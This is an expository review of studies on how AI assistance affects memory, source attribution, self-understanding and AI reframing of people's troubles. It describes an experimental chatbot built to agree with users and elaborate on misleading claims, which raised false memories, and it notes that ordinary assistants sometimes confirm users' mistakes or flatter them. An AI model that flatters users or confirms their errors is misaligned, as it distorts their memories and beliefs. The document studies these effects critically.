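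People also tend to remember information less well after offloading it. In one experiment in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. They couldn't see the original and their copy at the same time, so they had to hold pictures in memory or keep switching back. Half of them had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. These students looked back less and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test. In a second experiment, offloading still harmed memory when people knew that a test was coming. In a third, people who had to offload as much as possible but knew about the test avoided nearly all of the harm, so it is not inevitable.

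Offloading therefore helps when someone needs a result but doesn't need to remember it, and can count on having the record later, as with a shopping list. But when a client phones to propose a date and her notes are closed, Ruth will need to remember her explanation of why she lets people down.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

People can also misjudge their own knowledge after searching the internet. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) describes nine experiments on this effect. Half of the participants looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and the other half received the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, and Fisher reports that this happened even when their searches turned up nothing helpful.

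Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments and narrowed down its cause. Some participants did not search but saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations. They became as confident as participants who had searched. Glimpsing a text seems to make it feel familiar when people then read it in full, and they may mistake that familiarity for knowledge.

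Not every study has found that searching online inflates people's confidence in their own knowledge. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changes what people think they know, though this doesn't show that it has no effect. A separate, much-cited 2011 finding that hard trivia questions bring the internet to mind failed to replicate in two attempts, although its first author objected to how the replicators had designed their test. The evidence for inflated confidence is stronger than the evidence for that finding.

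*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) comes closer to testing source memory, in eight experiments on 1,917 people. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes one in which participants answered 50 questions with online help and later said whether each answer had come from their own knowledge or the internet. Google users made more mistakes than Wikipedia users and were more likely to credit online answers to their own memory. Ward attributes this to how seamless the connection to the internet is. If that is right, a completion that appears inside the user's own sentence should be even harder to distinguish from the user's own thoughts.

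### Whose idea was it?

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested source memory for work done with a chatbot. The 184 participants were adults in the United States and Britain, and most used AI at least several times a week. Each worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they entered five ideas of one to three keywords each, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea.

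A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini supplied the ideas for half of the problems and helped write half of the sentences. When participants had the chatbot at the idea stage, they could paste and trim its text but not type their own, which ensured that those ideas came from the chatbot. Each participant ended up with 40 sentences covering all four combinations of idea source (human or AI) and writing (with or without AI help).

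About a week later, participants saw these sentences mixed with 20 that they had never worked on. For each one they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. They did not see the original keywords. Fewer than a tenth had guessed that the session would test their memory of earlier work. The researchers' statistical model gives these rates of correct answers:

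| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source correct | Sentence's source correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written up an AI's idea in their own words, they answered correctly less often than the 50% expected by chance.

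One explanation comes from the source monitoring framework, a standard theory in memory research. It holds that people infer where a memory came from, rather than storing a label with it, using clues such as how much visual detail it has, what they felt at the time, and how much mental work they recall doing. Someone who explains an AI's idea in her own sentence does some mental work on it, and a week later, remembering that work can mislead her into thinking the idea was hers. When the AI writes up her own idea, its fluent sentence can mislead her into thinking the idea was the AI's.

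Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping the AI's role consistent, since people were more accurate when one source had supplied both the idea and the sentence. But some of that accuracy may not come from memory, because a person who has forgotten an idea's source and assumes it was whoever wrote the sentence will be right every time the AI did both. Participants were in fact least likely to recognize the all-AI sentences as something they had worked on (88%, compared with 98% for sentences that were entirely their own).

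A second statistical model separates remembering from guessing. It estimates that people who recognized an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they guessed, they tended to attribute ideas to themselves and sentences to the AI.

Participants rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average for AI ideas that they had written up themselves, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong.

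Suppose Ruth collects 20 possible explanations for her bad year, ten of her own and ten from a chatbot, and writes them all up in her own words. At the rates in the table, a week later she would recognize about nine of her own ideas as hers, but would also mistake about six of the chatbot's for her own. Of the roughly 15 explanations she then considered hers, about 40% would have come from the chatbot.

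The share depends on how much the chatbot contributed. If it had proposed only four of the 20 explanations, about one in seven of those she claimed as her own would be its work. She could also mistake her own ideas for the chatbot's. If it had worded her own ten ideas, she would credit it with three or four of them, and might dismiss an insight of her own as something a program told her.

Ruth might do better than these figures suggest. The researchers chose problems that would not stir emotions, and six participants said that sources were easier to remember on topics they already knew. Outside an experiment, people can often look back at the chat. The chatbot was also in a sidebar, so the results may not apply to completions that appear at the cursor.

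Forgetting where an idea came from does not make it false, and Ruth may have weighed it carefully before she accepted it. But if she believes the idea was her own, she can't discount it for having come from the chatbot. She also can't apply Christman's test, which depends on how she would react to the way she acquired a view. And if the chatbot makes the same suggestion next month, she may take it as independent support for an idea she thinks she worked out alone.

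### False memories of a robbery

AI can also affect what people remember of events. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the shop where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot.

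Some participants answered these questions in an online survey, and others answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The rest talked to a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with every answer. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

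| Condition | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details that each person could have accepted, not shares of people. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the effect probably came from the agreement and elaboration rather than from talking to a chatbot.

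A week later, the people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot had about as many false memories as before, while the other groups had more, as memories of the video faded. The gap between the chatbot group and the group that had received no misleading questions shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, and the gap between the chatbot and survey groups shrank from about 15 to 8. The chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the group that had received no misleading questions.

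The experiment shows that a chatbot built to mislead can distort people's memories of a video they watched once and had no stake in, but it did not measure how often ordinary assistants distort people's memories of their own lives. Still, ordinary assistants do sometimes go along with users' mistakes, and the harm in this experiment arose when the chatbot confirmed a mistake the user had already made.

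*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment by the same laboratory on 180 people. After reading an article, some participants read an honest or misleading summary of it, while others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. Misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading conversations increased them more. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the false claims also made people less confident in what they remembered correctly. PsyPost also notes that participants were tested immediately and that the material had no personal relevance to them.

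Pictures can have a similar effect. MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people saw photographs and later saw AI-altered versions. AI-generated videos made from the altered photographs roughly doubled false recollections, compared with seeing the originals again. The researchers mention therapeutic "memory reframing" as a possible use, which would apply the same effect to painful memories.

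### Summaries of one's own records

People are likely to read a summary of their own diary or meetings when their memory of the events has faded. The summary may add something that did not happen or leave out something that did.

The best evidence on additions comes from an experiment without AI. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), researchers read lists of about 20 words to students, who typed them into a computer file. The students counted backward for half a minute with the screen off, then got the file back and wrote down the words they had heard. The researchers left the file unchanged for three rounds, then secretly added a word to it during the fourth.

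All 72 students in the first experiment copied the extra word. Some said there was no chance it had been on the original list, so students who copied the word didn't always believe it belonged there. But when the researchers said they might have added a word and asked which one it was, only 28% picked it out when it was in the middle of the list, and 53% when it came first.

In a second experiment, 40 students took a recognition test without the file, minutes after using it. They remembered the added word as being on the list 60% of the time, nearly as often as words they had really heard (66%) and far more often than new words (2.5%).

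This is only partly like an assistant slipping an error into a summary of a user's notes, because a random word in a list doesn't contradict anything. Ruth would surely notice if a summary of her month included a holiday she never took, but she might not notice if it listed an apology to a client that she had only meant to make. People sometimes accept even a false report of their own opinions, so they may not question a plausible error.

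Omissions are more common, since a summary is meant to leave things out. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka found that people who were shown part of a word list they had studied recalled less of the rest than people who were shown none of it. A summary that repeats some of a month's events might similarly make the others harder to recall. That is an extrapolation from word lists, and a good summary could just as well remind its reader of a day they had forgotten.

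*Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023) studied recaps that a language model wrote of meetings its participants had attended. Participants gave consistent reasons for adding to a recap or editing it, but many different reasons for deleting from it, which shows how personal the choice of omissions is. They also wanted recaps that picked out what mattered to each of them. The study examined which designs people found useful and how their edits could improve the recaps. It did not test whether a recap changed what anyone remembered of the meeting.

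None of these experiments tested whether an AI summary of a person's own diary, meeting or conversation changes what they later recall. Zindulka and colleagues left summarizing to future work, but expect that AI summaries may further blur the line between a person's own text and the AI's.

An experimenter could test whether AI summaries change people's memories of their own experiences by having people keep a diary for a month and giving a random half of them an AI summary of it. A week later, everyone would describe the month from memory, and the researchers would compare the accounts with the diaries. They could also ask what the month had been like, because a summary such as "Ruth struggles with chronic lateness" could leave Ruth's memory of every job intact and still change how she understands them.

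### Thinking without the assistant afterwards

To find out whether AI help weakens people's thinking, researchers have to test them afterwards without it. The results depend heavily on what the comparison group did while the others used AI.

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students who worked alone, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. A second version of the chatbot withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped design. Its users did even better on the practice problems, and scored about the same on the exam as students who had worked alone.

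In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on fact-checking with 961 American adults, using a program of the same name that gathers evidence about disputed claims. One group used a guided version, in which they chose among ways of checking, such as examining the source or reading the arguments on each side, and gave provisional judgments as they went. A second group used an automated version that presented a verdict with its supporting evidence. A third checked claims on their own, using whatever websites and tools they liked, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, the researchers tested everyone who returned, this time without access to Althea.

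| Group | Correct just after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Althea, guided | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Althea, automated verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Own search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |

Both versions of Althea helped a great deal at first. On new claims ten days later, their users did no better than people who had read unrelated news, but also no significantly worse. The experiment therefore shows that people did not learn to check facts by watching the program, but provides no evidence that using it damaged their ability to do so. Their confidence had fallen along with their accuracy, so they did not have the inflated sense of knowledge that Fisher and colleagues found among people who searched.

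Guiding people through the evidence was no better than handing them a verdict, which is disappointing for designers who hope to protect users' judgment by involving them more. In earlier interviews with eight people, one user of the guided version had said, "I know why I believe this now". That may have been true of that claim, but the experiment suggests that such understanding does not become a general skill after one session. The guided version may also have done more of the thinking for users than its makers intended. The paper says in one place that the guided version withheld a verdict and in another that users received one after reviewing the evidence.

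Churina and colleagues also report that guided users kept better checking habits after ten days. That claim is weak because their measure recorded how much people's habits had changed since the task, but not whether they had improved or worsened.

The high score of people who did their own searching should be treated with caution as evidence for unaided practice, because the researchers recruited this group later and did not randomly assign people to it. Only 46% of its members came back, compared with 67% to 75% of the others, and those who returned may have been more able or motivated. The group still came out ahead after the researchers' worst-case adjustment for dropouts, but that adjustment can't make up for the missing randomization. A gain of 16 percentage points in accuracy on unfamiliar claims would also be surprising from sessions with a median length of 14 minutes.

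If AI help mainly displaces practice, that would explain why the school and fact-checking results seem to conflict on whether AI use does harm. Bastani's comparison students practiced alone, so students who let the chatbot solve problems for them fell behind. Althea's users were compared with people who did no fact-checking at all, so they missed no practice that the comparison group got.

Smaller studies point to losses as well. Churina and colleagues cite a month-long experiment by Rani and colleagues, which 67 people completed. Talking to a persuasive AI about news stories improved their accuracy immediately, but four weeks later their unaided accuracy had declined, mainly on fake stories. Zindulka and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of them than people who wrote alone or with a search engine. This is a loss of memory for content,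 though, and someone who forgets an essay may still be able to write another.

These experiments test skills that have right answers and that schools or employers make people practice, neither of which is true of explaining one's own conduct. If assistance harms people mainly by replacing practice, the harm depends on how often they would have practiced. Ruth edits manuscripts every working day, but she may try to work out why she lets people down only two or three times a year.

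## Studies of people reading AI reframings of their own troubles

Cognitive behavioral therapy gives people practice with questions like Ruth's. Some AI tools now do its core technique, cognitive restructuring or reframing, for the user. Studies of these tools are more relevant to self-understanding than experiments about fracking or plastic waste, because most had participants bring their own troubles. But they mainly measured how people felt afterward, and few recorded what people came to believe about themselves.

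### From a therapist's questions to a rewritten page

The technique rests on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's view that events trigger automatic thoughts, which trigger negative emotions. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes four steps. The patient identifies the thought, works out how it is distorted, challenges the distortion (such as by listing evidence for and against it), and then rebuts the thought. Common distortions include all-or-nothing thinking and catastrophizing (expecting the worst).

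Therapists often lead patients through these steps by asking questions, a style known as Socratic questioning. In *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale & Coding Manual*, Padesky (2020) suggests asking a depressed client what a situation seemed to say about them, their life and their future. A therapist might ask Ruth how many jobs she delivered late this year. Ruth knows the answer even though the therapist doesn't, and giving it may be enough to make her doubt what she wrote.

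Early mental health apps automated little of this. Wysa, for example, used AI to choose among replies that therapists had written in advance, according to *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating, and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025). Language models can write a new reframing for each user. For their study *Rewriting the Self* (2026), Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues built a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the whole procedure. They instructed the model to list the main thoughts and feelings in a user's journal entry, name any distortions, question whether the thoughts were accurate, and replace them with more balanced ones. It then had to acknowledge the user's feelings, identify their values, and rewrite the entry in the first person and in the user's own style. The user saw only the final version.

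Hiding the earlier steps changes the technique, because the model then both generates and answers the challenging questions, using only the journal entry. It could challenge the word "keep" in Ruth's sentence, but it would have no information about the fourteen jobs she delivered on time. Ruth would also see the conclusion without the reasoning behind it, so she couldn't tell whether the challenge was fair.

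The final instruction was to make the text "more positive, motivating" while keeping its essence. In one example the researchers gave the model, someone who no longer feels that their research means anything ends up resolving to seek meaningful experiences in daily life while pursuing professional goals. The reframing is more cheerful, but it drops the doubt about the research. This kind of loss can go unnoticed under the standards for judging reframings. *Crisp* (2025) lists actionability, specificity, empathy, positivity and rationality, and a reframing could do well on all five without the person recognizing it as their own view.

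### Twenty-eight rewritten stories

Yang and colleagues studied 28 people from universities in the northeastern United States in the summer of 2024. All but one were graduate students, all were under 35, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment. In a single session of about an hour, each person wrote for 10 to 15 minutes about a recent stressful experience, as if in a journal, then rated their feelings and the text. After reading GPT-4o's rewrite, they repeated both ratings. They then marked up and edited the rewrite while thinking aloud, and the researchers interviewed them.

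| Measure | Scale | Average change after reading the rewrite | Share of participants who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | -0.61 | 60.7% |
| Intensity of the main emotion | 1 to 10 | -1.39 | 75.0% |
| Positive feelings | 1 to 5 | +0.05 | 32.1% |
| Text represents my aspired self | 1 to 5 | +0.61 | 53.6% |
| Text represents my current self | 1 to 5 | -1.29 | 67.9% |
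| Text is my own writing | 1 to 5 | -1.93 | 78.6% |

It is hard to attribute the improvement in feelings to the reframing, because participants gave their first ratings just after dwelling on something stressful for ten minutes or more, when they probably felt worst. They might have calmed down while reading anything. A control group that reread its own writing, or read a rewrite that only tidied the prose, would have shown how much of the relief came from the new interpretation.

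The large drop in ownership ratings was mostly accurate, because participants first rated a text they had just written and then one that GPT-4o had rewritten. The drop suggests that they noticed the substitution.

It would be more worrying if people mistook the rewrite for their own work, and the figures suggest that some may have. Six of the 28 participants did not lower their rating at all, and the average fell by less than two of a possible four points. If people began near the top of the scale, as is likely for something they had written minutes earlier, they ended up near the middle. That may be fair, since the rewrite reused their facts and some of their phrases. But the question didn't separate the events from the interpretation, which often wasn't theirs.

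The lower rating for fit with the current self is also ambiguous. A reframing is supposed to offer a view that the person doesn't hold yet, so the rating could reflect a useful new perspective or a misrepresentation. Participants described both in the interviews.

One woman had written about a stressful experience in detail and with many metaphors, to capture the worry she had carried until the last moment. The AI cut this down to a story with a happy ending. It "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep," she said. Her complaint was that the rewrite had removed the tension, which for her was what the story was about, not that it had got the events wrong.

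Other participants had different complaints. One said the AI had misinterpreted what they wrote about meeting someone. A student whose visa status kept him from visiting his family was told that he could find ways to stay connected, which he called "empty talk". Another participant said that the relentless positivity made "my dark side seem even darker".

These people were fairly safe by the test for harm, because they evaluated the new version and rejected parts of it. But they were following study instructions to rate the text, cross out what didn't help and explain why. Someone reading a rewritten journal entry alone, without such instructions, may be less critical.

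### A mirror, another self or somebody else

Yang and colleagues found that participants understood the rewrites in three ways. Some described the AI as a mirror that reflected their own thoughts. Others felt they were reading another self, usually a more positive or capable one. A third group treated the AI as a social actor and judged its advice as they would a friend's or a stranger's. The researchers connect these reactions to how closely the text resembled participants' self-image, with the closest resemblance when they saw a mirror and the least when they saw a social actor.

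People who saw a mirror often felt understood. One was struck by the AI's use of the word "often", which captured a gray area that a flat statement would have missed. Another read the word "beneficial" in a rewrite of her thoughts about a past relationship, and said she had never considered the relationship in that way. If Taylor is right that words partly shape feelings, the word may have changed what the relationship meant to her.

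Several participants said that the first-person wording made the suggestions feel like their own thoughts. Yang and colleagues consider this a therapeutic advantage, since people absorb a new perspective more easily when it doesn't feel like advice. It is also the riskiest of the three reactions for epistemic autonomy, because people have little reason to check what they take to be their own thinking. One man concluded from the mirroring that his thoughts were "not stupid" and that he was "quite a normal person". He may well be right, but the AI had no evidence beyond what he had told it. Chatbots that confirm their users' interpretations create the same problem in ordinary conversations.

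Participants who were shown another version of themselves had mixed reactions. Some found it inspiring to read about the person they hoped to become. One compared it to watching themselves act in a television drama. The woman who had welcomed the word "beneficial" objected when the AI made plans for her in sentences beginning with "I", asking, "Why are you trying to be me?"

Participants who treated the AI as a social actor distanced themselves most from what it wrote. One didn't care what the AI thought "because it doesn't think". Another compared being told their emotions were valid to hearing a psychologist say something they already knew.

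The same person could react in more than one of these ways, so the reactions don't divide users into types. The participant who admired the word "often" also said that the first-person voice was putting words in their mouth. This is encouraging because it shows people judging a rewrite phrase by phrase.

A reframing that pleases its reader can be harder to judge than one that annoys them. One man had written about failing to help a neighbor, and the rewrite described him and his community acting together on shared values. He said this made him feel less alone, and that he could now identify with his neighbors as allies instead of "a bunch of random people". They may be allies, and he knows them far better than GPT-4o does. If they aren't, he now has a comforting but false picture of them, and the session would still score as a success on every rating in the study.

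People who adopt a reframing as their own without noticing can't report it in an interview. Everyone in this study also knew which text came from the AI and gave their ratings minutes later. In Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment, people who had put an AI's idea into their own words often claimed the idea as theirs after a week. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users edit a reframing until it sounds like them. Editing would help people correct mistakes, but might also make them more likely to forget that the interpretation came from the AI.

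Their other main suggestion avoids this difficulty. They would have the AI keep the first person for restating and validating what the user wrote, and say "you" when it offers a very different view. Several participants asked for this.

### Relief on a larger scale

The largest trial of AI reframing used a tool based on GPT-3, a much older model. In *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) put the tool on the website of the nonprofit Mental Health America and analyzed the results of 15,531 people. Users described a negative thought, the situation behind it and their emotion. The tool listed the distortions the thought might contain, with a likelihood for each, and proposed three reframings. Users chose one or wrote their own, then edited it or asked for more suggestions.

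Of 1,922 users, 68% reported a weaker emotion afterward, 25% reported no change, and 8% felt worse. The average drop was 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. About two thirds said the reframing had helped them deal with the thought, and 80% said they believed it. The survey used the phrase "the reframe I came with" whether the user had written the reframing or copied it from the list, so people who agreed with the statement were also accepting credit for the reframing.

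These results probably overstate the tool's benefit. Of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 64% left before the final survey, and those who found the exercise useless were presumably more likely to leave. Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned users only to different versions of the tool. In one comparison, people who could ask for more specific suggestions had a larger drop in emotion than people who couldn't (2.19 points against 1.77). The study had no group that wrote about its troubles without the AI, so it can't show how much the AI added.

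Feeling better and believing the reframing didn't always go together. Among people who began with strong emotions, above 7 out of 10, intensity fell by 2.13 points, compared with 0.95 for everyone else, partly because higher scores have more room to fall. Yet the people with strong emotions believed their reframings less, with an average rating of 3.65 out of 5 against 3.98. A drop in distress is therefore weak evidence that somebody has adopted a new view of themselves, in this trial or in Yang and colleagues' study.

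The tool also labeled distortions in users' thinking. When researchers tested the model on thoughts with known labels, its first choice among 13 distortions was right 63% of the time. That is far better than chance, but a user could still read that a thought was probably catastrophizing when it was a different distortion. Such an error could give users a false belief about their own thinking, and most would have had little basis for correcting it.

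Reframings by newer models seem effective at producing relief. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Herderich and Goldenberg in which GPT's reframings reduced negative emotions more than people's reframings did, even when participants knew an AI had written them. But Sharma and colleagues found that relief was uneven. Users whose thoughts were about hopelessness had a drop of only 1.11 points, and some people with complicated problems called the suggestions superficial.

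AI journaling apps generally ask questions and leave the writing to the user. One of them, MindScape, based its questions on data from the phones of 20 Dartmouth College students, such as how much they slept, walked and talked to others. The students reported better well-being over eight weeks. In *Not All Nudges Land*, Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (2026) compared 369 of their journal entries with the phone data. The behavior in question improved in the three days after 46% of entries, about what one would expect if writing the entry made no difference. Entries that stated an intention to change did no better overall than the rest. The students may still have benefited in ways their phones couldn't record. Few other studies have compared what people wrote about themselves with an independent record.

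The app's questions also influenced what the students wrote. About half of the answers contained an intention when the question invited students to set a goal or make a plan, compared with 9% when it invited open reflection. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the entries, and it agreed with human judges only about 70% of the time. An assistant can therefore affect whether users come across in their writing as having plans, even if it leaves all the writing to them.

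### Asking for a reframing or supplying one

Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, tested a GPT-4o chatbot instructed never to supply a reframing. It asked 100 employees of a large American technology company eleven questions about a stressful situation at work. The questions asked first about what had happened, then about the most troubling thought, and finally about other ways of seeing the situation. Employees' average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. This study also had no control group.

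The employees wrote every reinterpretation themselves, but the questions encouraged positive ones. One asked how seeing the trigger "as a challenge rather than a threat" would change their response. The next asked what perspectives would turn these challenges into opportunities. One employee came to see the situation "more as a challenge than a frustration", and another described a difficult project as "an exploration". An employee with an impossible workload might do better to see it as a reason to complain. Others reached less positive interpretations. One began the session feeling overwhelmed and unsupported by colleagues, and ended it wondering whether they were burned out.

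In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* (2025), Held, Pridgen and colleagues followed 61 adults who had four weeks of access to a chatbot that questioned them about their beliefs. Unseen by participants, a second AI supervised the conversation and a third estimated whether the user's belief was shifting. Participants used the chatbot about seven times on average. Their symptoms of depression, social anxiety, post-traumatic stress and obsessive-compulsive disorder fell by 0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. The study had no comparison group, so some of this decline may be ordinary fluctuation.

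Some users found the constant questions tedious. One said they no longer needed the program because they already knew what it would tell them and could think that way without it. Therapists hope for this result, since it suggests the person has learned the technique, but it could also mean the user had absorbed a few stock answers. A test on a new problem would help tell the two apart.

Therapists' preference for questions has little experimental support. *The Socratic Method in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, a 2015 review by Clark and Egan, found no direct evidence that the method benefits patients. *Evaluating the role and proposed benefits of the Socratic Method in CBT*, by Clark, Egan and colleagues, surveyed 13 expert researchers, who tended to consider the method potentially useful but not essential. A 2015 study by Braun and colleagues offers some indirect evidence in its favor. More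 Socratic questioning in a session predicted greater improvement in depressed patients' symptoms by the next one. Patients in *The Synergistic Process of Improvement in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Major Depression* said that such questions gave them insight and showed that the therapist was interested in them. But some also said it helped when the therapist pointed out that their thinking was unconstructive.

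*Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest randomized test with AI text. In the study, 389 adults in China, most of them students, imagined a setback, such as a friend not answering a message, and a negative thought about it. Each participant read one of four short texts that an AI had drafted and the researchers had edited, then wrote a more balanced thought of their own, which judges scored.

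| Text | Change in belief in the negative thought (1 to 7) | Change in negative feelings (1 to 7) | Quality of the person's own reframing (0 to 3) | Felt pressured or lectured (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | -0.29 | -0.25 | 1.40 | 3.00 |
| Empathy | -0.58 | -0.74 | 1.80 | 2.67 |
| Socratic questions | -0.77 | -0.51 | 2.02 | 3.41 |
| Empathy, then questions | -1.00 | -0.83 | 2.34 | 2.84 |

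Questions weakened the negative thought more than empathy did, but empathy improved people's feelings more. People who read only questions felt the most pressured, and starting with empathy largely removed that pressure. The quality scores are less impressive than they look because the judges gave top marks for separating facts from inferences, which the Socratic texts had just encouraged people to do.

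The experiment shows that questions can help people produce their own reframings. It doesn't show that this works better than giving people a finished reframing, because no group received one in place of its own thought. The main advantage of questions should be that they bring out private knowledge, as when a therapist's question brings out Ruth's delivery record. But the setbacks in the experiment were imaginary, so participants had no such knowledge to draw on.

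This advantage is in accuracy, so it would remain even if both methods brought equal relief. But supplying a reframing also has advantages. Some of Sharma and colleagues' users said they couldn't think of alternatives while they were upset, and more questions might only have reminded them that they were stuck. An assistant could ask first, then offer several reframings if the person has none. Choosing among several takes more judgment than accepting one, especially for someone who has already listed the relevant facts.

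### Telling the story again

None of these trials had people retell their story later without the AI, though a retelling would be the most direct evidence of a change in self-understanding. Researchers could randomly assign people with real troubles to write about them alone, read an AI's rewrite, or answer an AI's questions. A month later, each person would describe the same events to an interviewer who had seen none of the earlier versions. Independent judges could then check whether the account still contained the AI's interpretation and whether the person presented it as their own. Finally, the researchers could show participants where that interpretation came from and ask whether they wanted to keep it.

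The trial should include people with depression, for whom Beck developed the technique. Yang and colleagues' participants had no diagnosis, and many people in Held and colleagues' study scored below the levels that suggest a disorder. Depressed people might dismiss a cheerful rewrite as about somebody else, or they might trust their own account so little that they defer to the AI's, as in Byrne's cases of narrative deference.

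A later retelling could also show that people had adopted changes they resisted at first. While both versions were fresh in her mind, the woman who missed her jagged parts knew exactly what the AI had removed. A month later, she might find the version with the happy ending easier to remember.

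## Studies of AI that infers traits, feelings and intentions

When an AI reframes someone's thoughts, it starts from an account that the person has written. Assistants can also use records that people never meant as descriptions of themselves, such as meeting transcripts, heart rates and old messages, to infer what those people are like, how they feel or what they want, and then tell them.

### Personality profiles from work messages

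*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that profiles how a person communicates, so that an AI agent can later write as that person. Twenty employees of one large organization each exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and chat messages. An OpenAI model searched these for two to five examples of each of 23 habits, such as talkativeness, humor and conciseness. It used the examples to fill in a standard 92-item questionnaire about each employee, giving a rating from 1 to 5 and a short reason for each item. The employees answered the same questionnaire about themselves at work, which produced 1,840 pairs of ratings.

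The two ratings were identical 23.8% of the time, compared with 20% for numbers picked at random. They differed by 1.39 points on average. The program was better at ranking each person's traits from strongest to weakest. Across the questionnaire's six broad dimensions, the median correlation with the person's own ranking was 0.72. This may be partly because most office workers are more organized than aggressive in meetings, so a single generic profile could get the order roughly right for nearly everyone. The program was much worse at telling who scored higher or lower than their colleagues on a given dimension, with correlations ranging from 0.48 for expressiveness to -0.03 for manipulating impressions.

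The program's errors were mostly flattering. It rated people 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves on preciseness, which covers being structured, thoughtful and concise, and nearly half a point lower on verbal aggressiveness and manipulativeness. Shang and colleagues attribute this partly to people editing their work messages, which makes them look more organized than they may be. They also explain that the program assigned a low score when it found no examples of a habit, so it rated anyone who keeps their temper at work as calm.

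Each employee then compared the two sets of scores while thinking aloud, with the quoted evidence alongside. The researchers classified 411 of these judgments. People agreed with the program's score 141 times and defended their own rating against it 142 times. They adopted its score 31 times and chose one in between 42 times, so they revised their self-rating in about 18% of cases. In the other 55 cases they reached no clear decision. Elsewhere in the paper, Shang and colleagues report 99 compromises, or 24%, without explaining the difference. Only the lower figure fits their full breakdown.

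### Learning or deference

Some of the revisions look like learning. After reading excerpts from tense meetings, one person remembered them and admitted having felt uneasy at the time. People also had good reasons for rejecting scores. The program had mistaken one employee's sarcasm for sentimentality, and it had no record of the small talk before another employee's meetings officially began.

Other changes in employees' self-assessments are harder to trust. After reading examples of their structured communication, one employee decided they had been "a little harsh" on themselves, and another wanted to raise their own score. Yet structure was one of the habits that the program overrated most, by 1.39 points on average. A third employee concluded that they talked more than they had thought, but had also noticed that the program attributed other people's remarks to them as the meeting's host.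 If those remarks raised their talkativeness score, the employee's conclusion was false.

People readily accept flattering descriptions of themselves. In the 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual personality profiles. They rated the profiles very accurate, although everyone had received the same text. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports a similar bias with AI. People found made-up predictions more valid, personal and reliable when they were positive. Unlike Forer's students, the employees could check quotations, but a program instructed to find a few examples of a habit will find them for almost anyone in 90 days of messages. One employee saw this problem and asked how many brief messages there were for each long one.

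To test whether people are learning from the scores or deferring to them, researchers could secretly raise or lower some scores before the review and choose excerpts to match. People who are learning should accept the accurate scores much more often than the altered ones. Colleagues' ratings would provide an independent check, and a second questionnaire some weeks later would show whether the revisions lasted.

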